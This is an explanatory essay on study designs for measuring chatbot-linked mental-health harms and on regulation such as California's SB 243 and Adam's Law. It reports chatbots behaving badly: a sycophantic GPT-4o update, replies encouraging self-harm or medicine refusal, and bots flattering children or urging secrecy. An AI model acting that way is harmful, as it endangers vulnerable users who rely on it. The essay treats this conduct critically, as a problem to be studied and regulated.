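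Coroners can sometimes get records of what a person did online before they died. In 2022 a coroner in London examined the death of Molly Russell, aged 14, using data from Meta on her Instagram activity. Of the 16,300 posts she had saved, liked or shared in her last six months, 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. The coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

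Coroners in England and Wales investigate every suspected suicide, so a standard question about chatbot use would cover nearly all of them, not only those that reach the news. A yes or no answer would be almost useless, because many people use chatbots for everyday tasks such as finding recipes. Coroners could more usefully record whether the person had written to a chatbot about suicide, and whether it had encouraged them or referred them to help. The main source of bias is that coroners may look for chats only when the family mentions them. Locked phones and deleted conversations would also make the count too low. To learn how common such chats are among people who did not die by suicide, researchers could examine the phones of people of similar age who died in accidents, with their families' permission.

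Screening health records, as the Danish and Vanderbilt studies did, covers many more patients at little cost. It would improve greatly if clinicians routinely asked patients about chatbot use and researchers published how many patients were asked each month.

### Working backwards from the illness

In a *case-control study*, researchers start with people who are already ill and look back at what they did before. Suppose they find 200 patients with a first episode of psychosis and 400 healthy people of the same age and sex from the same areas. They then find out who used a chatbot for more than two hours a day in the month before the patient's diagnosis.

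| | Patients | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 40 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 160 | 360 |

The odds of being a heavy user are 40 to 160 among the patients and 40 to 360 in the comparison group. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of 2.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 3.6. For a rare illness, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. The study needs only 600 people, whereas a trial would need about 80,000 person-years in each group to detect a doubled risk of such an illness.

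The researchers chose how many patients to include, so the table doesn't contain a rate of first episodes. They can estimate one by combining the table with a base rate from another source. If 10% of the population are heavy users, as in the comparison group, and 26.6 people per 100,000 have a first episode each year, the annual rate would be about 53 per 100,000 among heavy users and 24 per 100,000 among everyone else. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would add about 30 first episodes per 100,000 heavy users each year.

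Memory could distort the result. Patients and their families have often spent weeks trying to explain what went wrong, so they may recall long nights with a chatbot that a healthy person would forget. Usage data from the participants' own accounts would be more reliable. Researchers could also miss a real effect if they recruited the healthy comparison group through an online advertisement, because those volunteers might be unusually heavy users of technology.

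### Illness as a cause of chatbot use

The biggest threat to these studies is *reverse causation*, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Psychosis often develops gradually. Someone may sleep badly, avoid friends and become absorbed in odd ideas for months before anyone recognises an illness, and any of these could lead them to spend more time with a chatbot.

Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of mental illness rather than a cause, as Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who described Ms. A's case, points out in an article from UCSF (2026). One of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. Sarma also thinks chatbots might trigger psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or make illness start sooner or become more severe in people who were going to fall ill anyway. Different patients may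 fit different explanations, and illness and chatbot use may also make each other worse.

In the invented case-control study, suppose 20 of the 40 heavy users among the patients had started using the chatbot heavily only after their first strange beliefs. If the researchers count only chatbot use before those beliefs began, 20 of the 200 patients (10%) were heavy users, the same share as in the comparison group (40 of 400). The odds ratio falls from 2.25 to 1, and the apparent doubling of risk disappears.

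Nobody knows exactly when an illness began, so researchers often ignore whatever happened in a fixed period before the diagnosis, known as a *lag*. With a six-month lag, they would count only chatbot use from more than six months before the diagnosis. This excludes much of the use that early illness could explain, but not all of it, because some people have symptoms for years before they are diagnosed.

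A lag can also exclude real harm. Ms. A became delusional within a day or two of starting heavy use, so if the chatbot caused her illness, even a one-month lag would discard all the evidence. Researchers should therefore report results for several lags. An association that persists with a six-month lag is harder to explain by early illness. One that appears only in the last week could mean that chatbots act quickly or that people turn to them as they fall ill, and a lag can't show which.

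Chat logs can help establish whether heavy use or illness came first, because they show when the hours of use rose and when signs of a delusion first appeared. If the hours rose for weeks before any strange belief appeared, the illness is less likely to have come first, though the person may have held the belief for some time before writing about it. Relatives' recollections and sleep records from a phone or watch could help date the start of the illness independently of the logs.

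Researchers could also look at activities that are unlikely to cause delusions. If late-night web searches and music streaming rose as steeply before admission as chatbot use did, sleeplessness or the illness itself would be the likely reason for all three. If only chatbot use rose, the chatbot would be a more plausible cause, although a person with a new delusion may turn to a chatbot because it replies.

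To learn whether chatbots make an existing illness worse, researchers would need to study people who are already ill. They could compare how long episodes last, how often patients relapse, and whether they keep taking their medicine. Studying whether patients miss more doses after a chatbot advises them against a drug, for example, would be less open to reverse causation than comparing heavy and light users in general. But patients who already want to stop may ask for that advice, so researchers would need to know whether they wanted to stop before they consulted the chatbot.

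Even if heavy use is only a symptom, a sudden jump in night-time use might warn a patient's doctor of a relapse, as a change in showering warns Sarma.

### Comparing people with themselves

Heavy and light users differ in many ways that researchers can't measure. One way around this is a *case-crossover study*, which compares what people did just before a crisis with what the same people did in an earlier period without one. Genes, childhood and personality are the same in both periods, so they can't explain a difference.

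Donald Redelmeier and Robert Tibshirani used this design in 1997 to study mobile phones and car crashes. They checked the phone records of 699 drivers who had crashed, looking at the minutes before the crash and the same time on earlier days. The risk of a crash was about four times as high when drivers were using a phone. The researchers needed the times of the calls but not their content.

Researchers could compare people's chatbot use in the week before an emergency visit with their use in a week two months earlier. Suppose 300 people take part. Sixty used a chatbot heavily only in the week before the visit, and 30 only in the earlier week. The estimated relative risk is 60 divided by 30, or 2. The other 210 people were heavy users in both weeks or in neither, so they don't affect the estimate.

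Factors that change from week to week can still distort the comparison. A bereavement or a run of sleepless nights, for example, could increase both chatbot use and the risk of a crisis. The design is also very vulnerable to reverse causation, because the illness is likely to be worst in the week before an emergency visit and could itself increase chatbot use. And if everyone's chatbot use is growing, use will tend to be higher in the later week for that reason alone. Researchers can measure this growth by comparing the same two weeks in people who had no crisis.

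This design works best for harms that appear and pass quickly. It would be suitable for studying whether an all-night conversation triggers a suicidal crisis the next day, but it would work poorly for the isolation that Laura Reiley suspects in her daughter's case, which would build up over months.

### Joining chat logs to health records

Linking company records to health records would come closest to filling in the table for the imaginary country with real numbers. The company's records show who used the chatbot, when and how, and the health service's records show who became ill.

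To protect privacy, an independent body could link the chat data to health records. The company would invite a random sample of users to take part. For those who agreed, the independent body would replace each name with a code. The company would send ch data and the health service would send diagnoses under that code, and neither would see the other's data. Researchers would work on a secure system and could take away only totals.

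The sample would have to be large. Among a million users, about 266 would have a first episode of psychosis in a year at the usual rate. If 5% of the million were heavy users, they would have about 13 first episodes if heavy use had no effect on risk, and about 27 if it doubled the risk. With only 10,000 users, researchers would expect fewer than three first episodes in total.

Consent is necessary, but it changes who is in the study. People who suspect that a company is watching them are unlikely to agree, and they may be the ones closest to psychosis. People who believe that a chatbot harmed them may be especially keen to take part. Researchers could at least compare those who agreed with everyone the company invited, by age, country and hours of use.

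The text of a conversation is the hardest part to protect. A chat about a dead brother, an employer and a rare illness can identify someone even without a name, and it may include details about relatives who never consented. In JMIR's *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, one respondent wanted companies to share de-identified conversations so that researchers could independently assess how common harms are. This would help outsiders check companies' figures, but it wouldn't show who fell ill. In a linked study, it would be safer if the company's software supplied hours of use and counts of worrying messages, and researchers read a small number of full logs with additional consent. Any errors made by the company's detector would then affect the results.

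Surveillance could also change what people say. If users think a hospital or insurer may read their chats, some will stop confiding in a chatbot. That could be good or bad for them, and it would make the logs less informative.

UCSF and Stanford University have planned one of the first studies to compare the chat logs of people with mental illness to their medical history and treatment records. UCSF said in January 2026 that the study would start later that year. Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that predict an acute crisis, so that companies could restrict access or alert a child's parents.

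The study could show which patterns of use tend to go with worse outcomes in patients, but if everyone in it is already ill, it can't show how often chatbots harm people in general. A marker that works well among patients may raise many more false alarms among ordinary users.

### Using the dates of product changes

Companies often release a new model or feature in some places before others. If the places don't otherwise differ, comparing them is close to running an experiment. The comparison also avoids much of the problem of reverse causation, because a person's illness can't have caused the release.

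Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that already had Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. They found that students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived.

In an invented example, a chatbot's new memory feature launches in region A in April and in region B in July. Between the first and second quarters, emergency visits for psychosis rise from 10 to 12 per 100,000 people in region A and from 10 to 11 in region B. The rise in region B suggests that visits in region A would have risen by 1 per 100,000 without the feature, so the feature's estimated effect is the remaining 1 per 100,000.

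One such opportunity arose in April 2025, when OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to past conversations, starting with paying subscribers outside the European Union, the UK and some neighbouring countries. Later that month it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so for a time American subscribers had both changes while European subscribers had only the update. If memory was responsible for many cases, delusions should have increased more in the United States than in Europe. Few health systems were recording chatbot use then, but researchers could still compare admissions for psychosis.

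Comparing psychosis rates in regions with and without a chatbot feature would probably reveal nothing unless the effect was large. Suppose ten million people in one region have the feature for three months and ten million similar people elsewhere don't. About 665 people in each group would normally have a first episode of psychosis during those months. A study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 16%, but could easily miss one of 5%. Regional statistics also include people who never use the chatbot, which makes any effect look smaller.

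Comparing regions can also mislead, because a company may launch a feature first where laws are lenient or users are keen, and hospitals there may change how they record psychosis in the same month. Companies could avoid this by choosing at random which accounts get a new feature first. They already run many such tests to measure how much people use a product. Linking the test groups to health records, with consent, would show whether the feature also affects health.

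### What researchers were building in 2026

Most of the new work so far involves collecting accounts and agreeing on priorities. In February 2026 the campaign group Fairplay announced that it was joining the new AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, founded by Zak Stein. Fairplay (2026) invited adults to submit stories about marked changes in behaviour, mood or relationships after prolonged chatbot use. The form is anonymous and takes 10 to 15 minutes.

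The wording is sensible because it allows for people whose lives improved. But the form will collect cases much as the Human Line Project's does, so it will have no denominator either, and anonymity will make it hard to tell whether the same person has written to both groups. It also excludes anyone under 18, which protects children, but researchers will have to learn about them another way.

A coalition with the same founder and mostly the same partners, now called the AI Psychological Research Coalition, held a conference at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026. The coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) describes the conference as a gathering of psychologists and civil society leaders. According to SmarterArticles, the attendees agreed on seven areas for urgent research, the first being mental illness, including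 crises and deaths. They also planned shared research infrastructure and a literature review that they will keep updating.

Shared infrastructure could be more valuable than another collection of stories, especially if it gave different teams the same definitions and questions. The coalition includes campaigners and describes its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". Its involvement in advocacy is a good reason for it to publish its definitions and planned analyses before it collects the data, but not a reason to dismiss its findings.

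Lack of access to company records remains the main obstacle. Eric Lin, a psychiatrist and researcher at Stanford, told Mills Rodrigo that he wished the large model companies were more transparent with their data. US Senator Chris Coons has co-led a bill to give independent researchers access to data from social media platforms, and in September 2025 he was developing a similar one for AI companies. Prinstein (2025) told him in *“Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots” Questions for the Record* that legislation like the social media bill was essential. A law that opened up only usage data would let outsiders repeat OpenAI's weekly estimates. To calculate an excess risk, they would also need permission to find out which users later became ill.

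## How should regulators and companies act before the rate is known?

A study that links chat logs to health records would take years, and governments have already begun to act without one. California adopted its first law on companion chatbots in October 2025 and a much stricter one eleven months later. Both times, lawmakers had cases, usage figures and tests of chatbots' replies, but no measured rate of harm.

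### Act, wait or count?

Søren Dinesen Østergaard thinks governments know enough to regulate. He told Aarhus University that letting companies decide whether their own products are safe enough is "simply too risky", although he also said a causal link is difficult to prove. These statements are compatible because he is arguing about who should judge the risk, not how large it is. He also wants controlled trials before anyone uses chatbots for psychotherapy.

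In Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and his co-author Ramos go further and call for an agency to enforce safety standards, with stress tests before release and continuous monitoring afterwards, much as the FDA regulates medicines. They concede that the FDA's existing process for chatbots is so slow that products are obsolete by the time it certifies them. They also want screening tools to keep vulnerable people, including socially isolated people, away from chatbots. Such tools would turn away many people who would not have been harmed, including some who have nobody else to talk to.

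State officials and campaigners have also pressed for action. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. They cited incidents in which six people died and asked for safety tests, warnings and recall procedures, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). In Wolffe's *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said "Kids are dying now" and objected that California's first law, SB 243, would not require any reports from companies until July 2027.

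In California, people have argued for waiting mainly by objecting to particular bills. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm. A trade association said companies would respond by offering minors no chatbots at all. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors (quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)*, 2026). His concern was reasonable, because no developer can show that a language model is incapable of a bad reply. But he was objecting to a broad restriction, and didn't argue that the state should do nothing until someone had measured the rate of harm.

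The industry group TechNet and its allies came closer to arguing for delay. In January 2026, when SB 243 had been in force for less than two weeks, they opposed a bill to tighten its rules on sexual content, writing that there was "no demonstrated need" and that nobody had yet seen how the law worked. But in 2025 a TechNet coalition had opposed a draft of SB 243 that required annual reports and outside audits. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) records the coalition's view that these requirements would add significant costs for general-purpose models without reducing risk much. The coalition's main complaint, that the draft covered too many products, is reasonable, but people who want evidence before new rules have a strong reason to support collecting it.

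The American Medical Association (AMA) and a group of researchers at Stanford and two other universities put more weight on measurement. MedCity News' *AMA Calls on Congress to Improve Safeguards for AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that the AMA asked for continuous safety monitoring and the reporting of adverse events. The AMA also wants immediate limits. Henry's *AI chatbots and mental health* lists a ban on chatbots diagnosing or treating mental illness and a requirement that all chatbots recognise suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Some of the AMA's aims conflict. Letting users delete their conversations, as it wants, would protect their privacy but prevent anyone from learning from those conversations after a death.

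University researchers wrote to the FDA in December 2025, and four of the six recommendations in their letter (Stanford HAI, 2025) concern testing and reporting. Outside researchers usually test a model through an interface for programmers, but ordinary users get a version with memory, custom personalities and frequent updates. A fault in one version may be absent from the other, so the letter's writers want access to the version people use. They also want an independent body to test chatbots, as a US government institute already does for face-recognition software.

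Even this group doesn't propose waiting for the results. It asks for designs that prevent sycophancy. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, by researchers at the same universities, makes nine recommendations, and the first four are rules about how chatbots should behave. The practical disagreement is therefore over which actions can go ahead before the rate is known.

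### Vivid cases and small percentages

A detailed description can lead people to overlook how common something is. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each person described was to be an engineer. Some participants were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Both sets of participants gave nearly the same answers. Giving too little weight to such proportions is called *base-rate neglect*.

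They should have given different answers for the two groups. If a sketch is four times as likely to fit an engineer as a lawyer, the probability that it describes an engineer is about 90% in the first group and 63% in the second. A chat log full of sleepless nights and strange beliefs is like one of these sketches, because a reader may feel equally sure that the chatbot caused the illness whether few or many such illnesses would have occurred without it.

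Telling readers that a case is unusual may not help much. Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett (1980) showed people an interview with a prison guard who came across as either humane or brutal. The interview affected viewers' opinions of guards in general, even when the researchers had told them this guard was not typical.

A related claim is that people care more about one named person than about many anonymous ones, which psychologists call the *identifiable-victim effect*. In the best-known experiment, *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while people who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14. People who read both gave $1.43.

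This well-known effect may be much weaker than people think. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the experiment with 1,004 people and found essentially no difference between the named girl and the statistics. Their participants made only hypothetical donations, so the original result could still hold when real money is at stake. But their reanalysis of earlier studies also suggested that journals had favoured positive results. It would be rash to assume that legislators supported a law only because it bears the name of a child who died.

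Percentages can mislead people in the opposite direction. Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. 41% refused when they read that 20 out of 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, but only 21% refused when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. The risk is the same, but the first wording makes readers picture 20 people.

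A large denominator can also make lives seem to matter less. In a 1997 study led by David Fetherstonhaugh, people thought it more worthwhile to save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than the same number in a camp of 250,000. Readers could make the same mistake with OpenAI's 0.15%, although the headcount of more than a million people a week is no better as a measure of harm. A company could reduce the risk of misreading either figure by publishing both, along with a comparison with similar people who don't use its product, but no company has that comparison.

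### A decision with invented numbers

Imagine a chatbot with 10 million users. In a year it causes 100 serious harms, such as suicide attempts that would not otherwise have happened, and prevents 200 equally serious ones. Its developer could leave it alone, withdraw it, or repair a fault. The repair would stop the chatbot from causing 80 of the 100 harms, but would also make it a little less helpful, so it would prevent 190 harms instead of 200.

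| Option | Harms caused | Harms prevented | Compared with no chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 100 | 200 | 100 fewer harms |
| Withdraw it | 0 | 0 | No difference |
| Repair it | 20 | 190 | 170 fewer harms |

Withdrawing the chatbot prevents 100 serious harms but allows 200 that the chatbot would have prevented, so it leads to 100 more than doing nothing. The repair leads to 70 fewer than doing nothing. Someone who knew only about the 100 victims might choose withdrawal, and someone who knew only that the chatbot did more good than harm might leave the fault in place.

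Nobody knows the real numbers, so it helps to work out how wrong they could be before the decision changed. An action improves matters if

share of caused harms it stops × harms caused > share of benefits it loses × harms prevented.

The repair stops 80% of the caused harms and loses 5% of the benefits. The table also includes a daily time limit, which in this example stops 50% of the caused harms and loses 30% of the benefits.

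| Action | Caused harms stopped | Benefits lost | Helps if, for every 100 harms prevented, the chatbot causes more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| Daily time limit | 50% | 30% | 60 |
| Repair | 80% | 5% | 6 |

Suppose researchers know only that the chatbot prevents 200 harms and causes between 20 and 500. The repair is justified anywhere in that range. Withdrawal is justified only if the chatbot causes more than 200 harms, and the time limit only if it causes more than 120. The developer could therefore make the repair immediately, but deciding on withdrawal or the time limit would require much better data.

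These decisions depend on the balance between harms and benefits, so they would be the same if both were ten times as common. The rate of harm matters when an action has other drawbacks. If the repair cost $7 million a year, the developer would pay $100,000 for each of the 70 harms avoided. If both harms and benefits were 100 times rarer, it would pay $10 million per harm avoided, and the money might do more good elsewhere. Withdrawal has a far larger drawback of this kind, because 10 million people would lose a tool that most of them use for work and study.

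An average can also hide a group that needs different treatment. Suppose that minors suffer 60 of the 100 harms the chatbot causes but account for only 30 of the 200 it prevents. Closing the chatbot to minors alone would lead to 30 fewer harms, although closing it to everyone would lead to 100 more. A regulator considering an age limit therefore needs separate figures for minors and adults.

Delay can also cause harm. If the developer postponed the repair for a three-year study, 210 more people would be seriously harmed on balance. If it made the repair at once and the study then showed that the chatbot had never caused any harm, the repair would have deprived 30 people of a benefit. Withdrawing the chatbot during the study would lead to 300 more harms if the original numbers were right.

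It is reasonable to fix a fault before its rate is known if people who know the subject agree that the reply is bad, others can reproduce it, and the correction would have few downsides for users. A reply that tells a manic patient to refuse his medicine would probably meet these conditions. Whether a chatbot should discuss suicide with a distressed adult at all is much harder to decide, because the clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI often disagreed, and refusing could leave some people with nobody to talk to.

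A repair can also do more harm than good. If it prevented 10 harms but cut off 40 benefits by driving away people who relied on the chatbot for support, the result would be a net loss of 30. The developer can reduce this risk by giving the change to some users first and watching for signs of trouble both in those users and in the rest. Companies can also reverse a bad change quickly, without waiting for anyone to count the people harmed, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

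Removing a whole model is harder to judge. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and some users protested that they had lost a companion. The company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The protests show that these users valued the model, but not that it was good for them, because people who had become dependent on it would also have protested.

### Can benefits to some excuse harm to others?

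Many people will object to subtracting one group's injuries from another group's benefits. The 200 people the chatbot helps are not the 100 it harms, and a stranger's recovery does not help a bereaved mother. The philosopher John Rawls made a similar objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. He wrote that it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". If this objection is right, a company that knows how to prevent an injury must do so, however many other people its product helps.

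Defenders of the calculation reply that the 200 are just as real as the 100. If a regulator withdraws the chatbot, some people who would have lived will die, and their families will probably never know why. Ignoring those deaths because nobody can name the victims would also fail to treat people as separate individuals who each matter.

The history of the oral polio vaccine shows how regulators can respect both arguments. The vaccine prevented far more paralysis than it caused, so health officials in the United States kept using it for decades, even though it paralysed about eight people there a year. Once polio had stopped circulating in the country and a safer injected vaccine offered good protection, they could no longer justify those injuries, and in 2000 the United States switched to the injected vaccine. The government had also set up a scheme to compensate people injured by vaccines,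 in recognition that they had been harmed by something that benefited everyone.

The total benefit justified continuing to vaccinate, but it did not excuse injuries that doctors could avoid. Likewise, the chatbot's 200 benefits in the invented example are a reason not to withdraw it, but they do not excuse leaving out the repair. The comparison with vaccines also favours the critics of chatbot companies in two ways. Parents could read about the vaccine's known risk before agreeing to it, whereas nobody can tell a chatbot user what the risk is. Health officials also had good evidence that the vaccine prevented more harm than it caused, and no one has shown this for chatbots.

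### What current rules will reveal

Several governments now require or request information from chatbot companies, but none of these measures will produce a rate of harm.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Cases, rates or neither? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force; annual reports begin in July 2027 | Neither; a count of crisis notices |
| California's Adam's Law | Signed; most duties begin in July 2027 | Cases involving children |
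| Federal Trade Commission orders | Sent to seven companies in September 2025 | Possibly rates of use, but not of harm |
| Attorneys general's letter | Sent in December 2025; not legally binding | Cases, if companies comply |
| FDA advisory committee | Met in November 2025; advice only | Neither |
| EU serious-incident rules | In force for the most powerful general-purpose models; postponed for high-risk systems | Cases, reported to regulators |

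SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots. Companies that run the chatbots covered by the law must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many of these referrals they made in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) limits the report to this information, so it will not include the number of users.

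Without the number of users, the counts of crisis notices will be hard to interpret. Suppose one company has 50 million users and issues a million notices, while another has a million users and issues 100,000. The first issues ten times as many notices in total, but the second issues five times as many per user. Even a rate per user would depend on how well each company's software detects a crisis.

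The July 2025 draft would have given the public more information by requiring companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts among users and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. The second figure would have measured a fault in the product, which a count of notices cannot do. Legislators removed both figures and the outside audits before the bill passed. Stanford HAI called the reporting requirement "a step in the right direction", but asked for standard methods and access for researchers.

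Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. It applies mainly to chatbots that allow children. In a California State Senate press release, Raine's parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward". OpenAI, which they are suing, also supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

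Some of its rules target specific faults. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious, flattering a child excessively or encouraging a child to hide that they use it. These rules are justified even without knowing the rate of harm, because a child loses little when a chatbot stops claiming to have feelings.

Other rules are closer to the time limit in the invented example. By default, a child may chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation to the next, with some exceptions from age 16. These limits could stop the long conversations that appear in many reported cases, but they might cut off a teenager who is getting useful help. Parents who link their account to their child's can change the settings, so a mistaken limit does less harm to those families. Teenagers whose parents never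 link an account can't change the defaults, and they may have the fewest other people to talk to.

If a company decides that a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the law requires it to either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This is less strict than Lecher's report that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat. A company could choose the crisis line every time. However, it must also tell a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

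In that situation the company must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which could preserve the best evidence about a case. From July 2027, anyone will be able to report an incident directly to the company, and by 2028 the attorney general must set up a separate complaints system. But the law doesn't require companies to publish the incidents or report them to health researchers. It also covers only children, who made up 7% of the accounts that the Human Line Project collected.

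Outside auditors must check the larger companies by 2029, but companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The auditors will examine whether a company follows the law and how it tested its safeguards, but not how many children became ill. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that California has also enacted AB 1405, a broader law on AI audits. As a result, Adam's Law will no longer contain its own rules on auditors' independence. The public will see only a summary of each audit.

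In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide data that could help supply a denominator for the rate of harm. Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry* reports that the FTC wanted to know users' age groups, how much time they spend with companion chatbots, and how common sexual conversations with minors are. These figures could show how many children use the products heavily, but not how many became ill, because the companies don't have that information.

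The FTC used a power to conduct broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. It did not announce when it would finish, according to Lennett in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. An earlier FTC study of social media and video companies began with similar orders in December 2020 and led to a report in September 2024. If the chatbot study took as long, its report would describe products that had since changed several times.

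The attorneys general asked for more immediate measures, including incident logs, response timelines and notices to users who were exposed to harmful replies, according to 9to5Mac. They also want outside auditors to be able to publish findings without a company's approval, Storyboard18 reports. A public log would help researchers see whether different people had met the same fault, but it would count bad replies rather than injured people. The letter can't compel a company to publish one, but its signatories can go to court, and at least six of their states have since sued OpenAI.

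The FDA's committee on digital health met on 6 November 2025 to discuss what evidence manufacturers should provide before approval of mental health devices that use generative AI, and how to monitor those devices afterwards. The agency had not authorised any such device at the time, so there were no patients using an authorised device to count. The discussion may shape future trials of therapy chatbots, but it did not require companies to report on general assistants such as ChatGPT.

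The EU's AI Act comes closest to the reporting system for medicines. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to regulators. These include deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system directly or indirectly led to. A voluntary code sets deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious physical or mental harm. Lawmakers have postponed a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, a category that usually excludes ordinary chatbots.

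A company can report only the incidents it learns about, and it must decide whether its model contributed, which is often disputed. European regulators could therefore receive a few well-documented deaths and almost none of the delusions that ended in recovery. The Act doesn't require developers to publish these reports, so outside researchers may not see even the reported cases.
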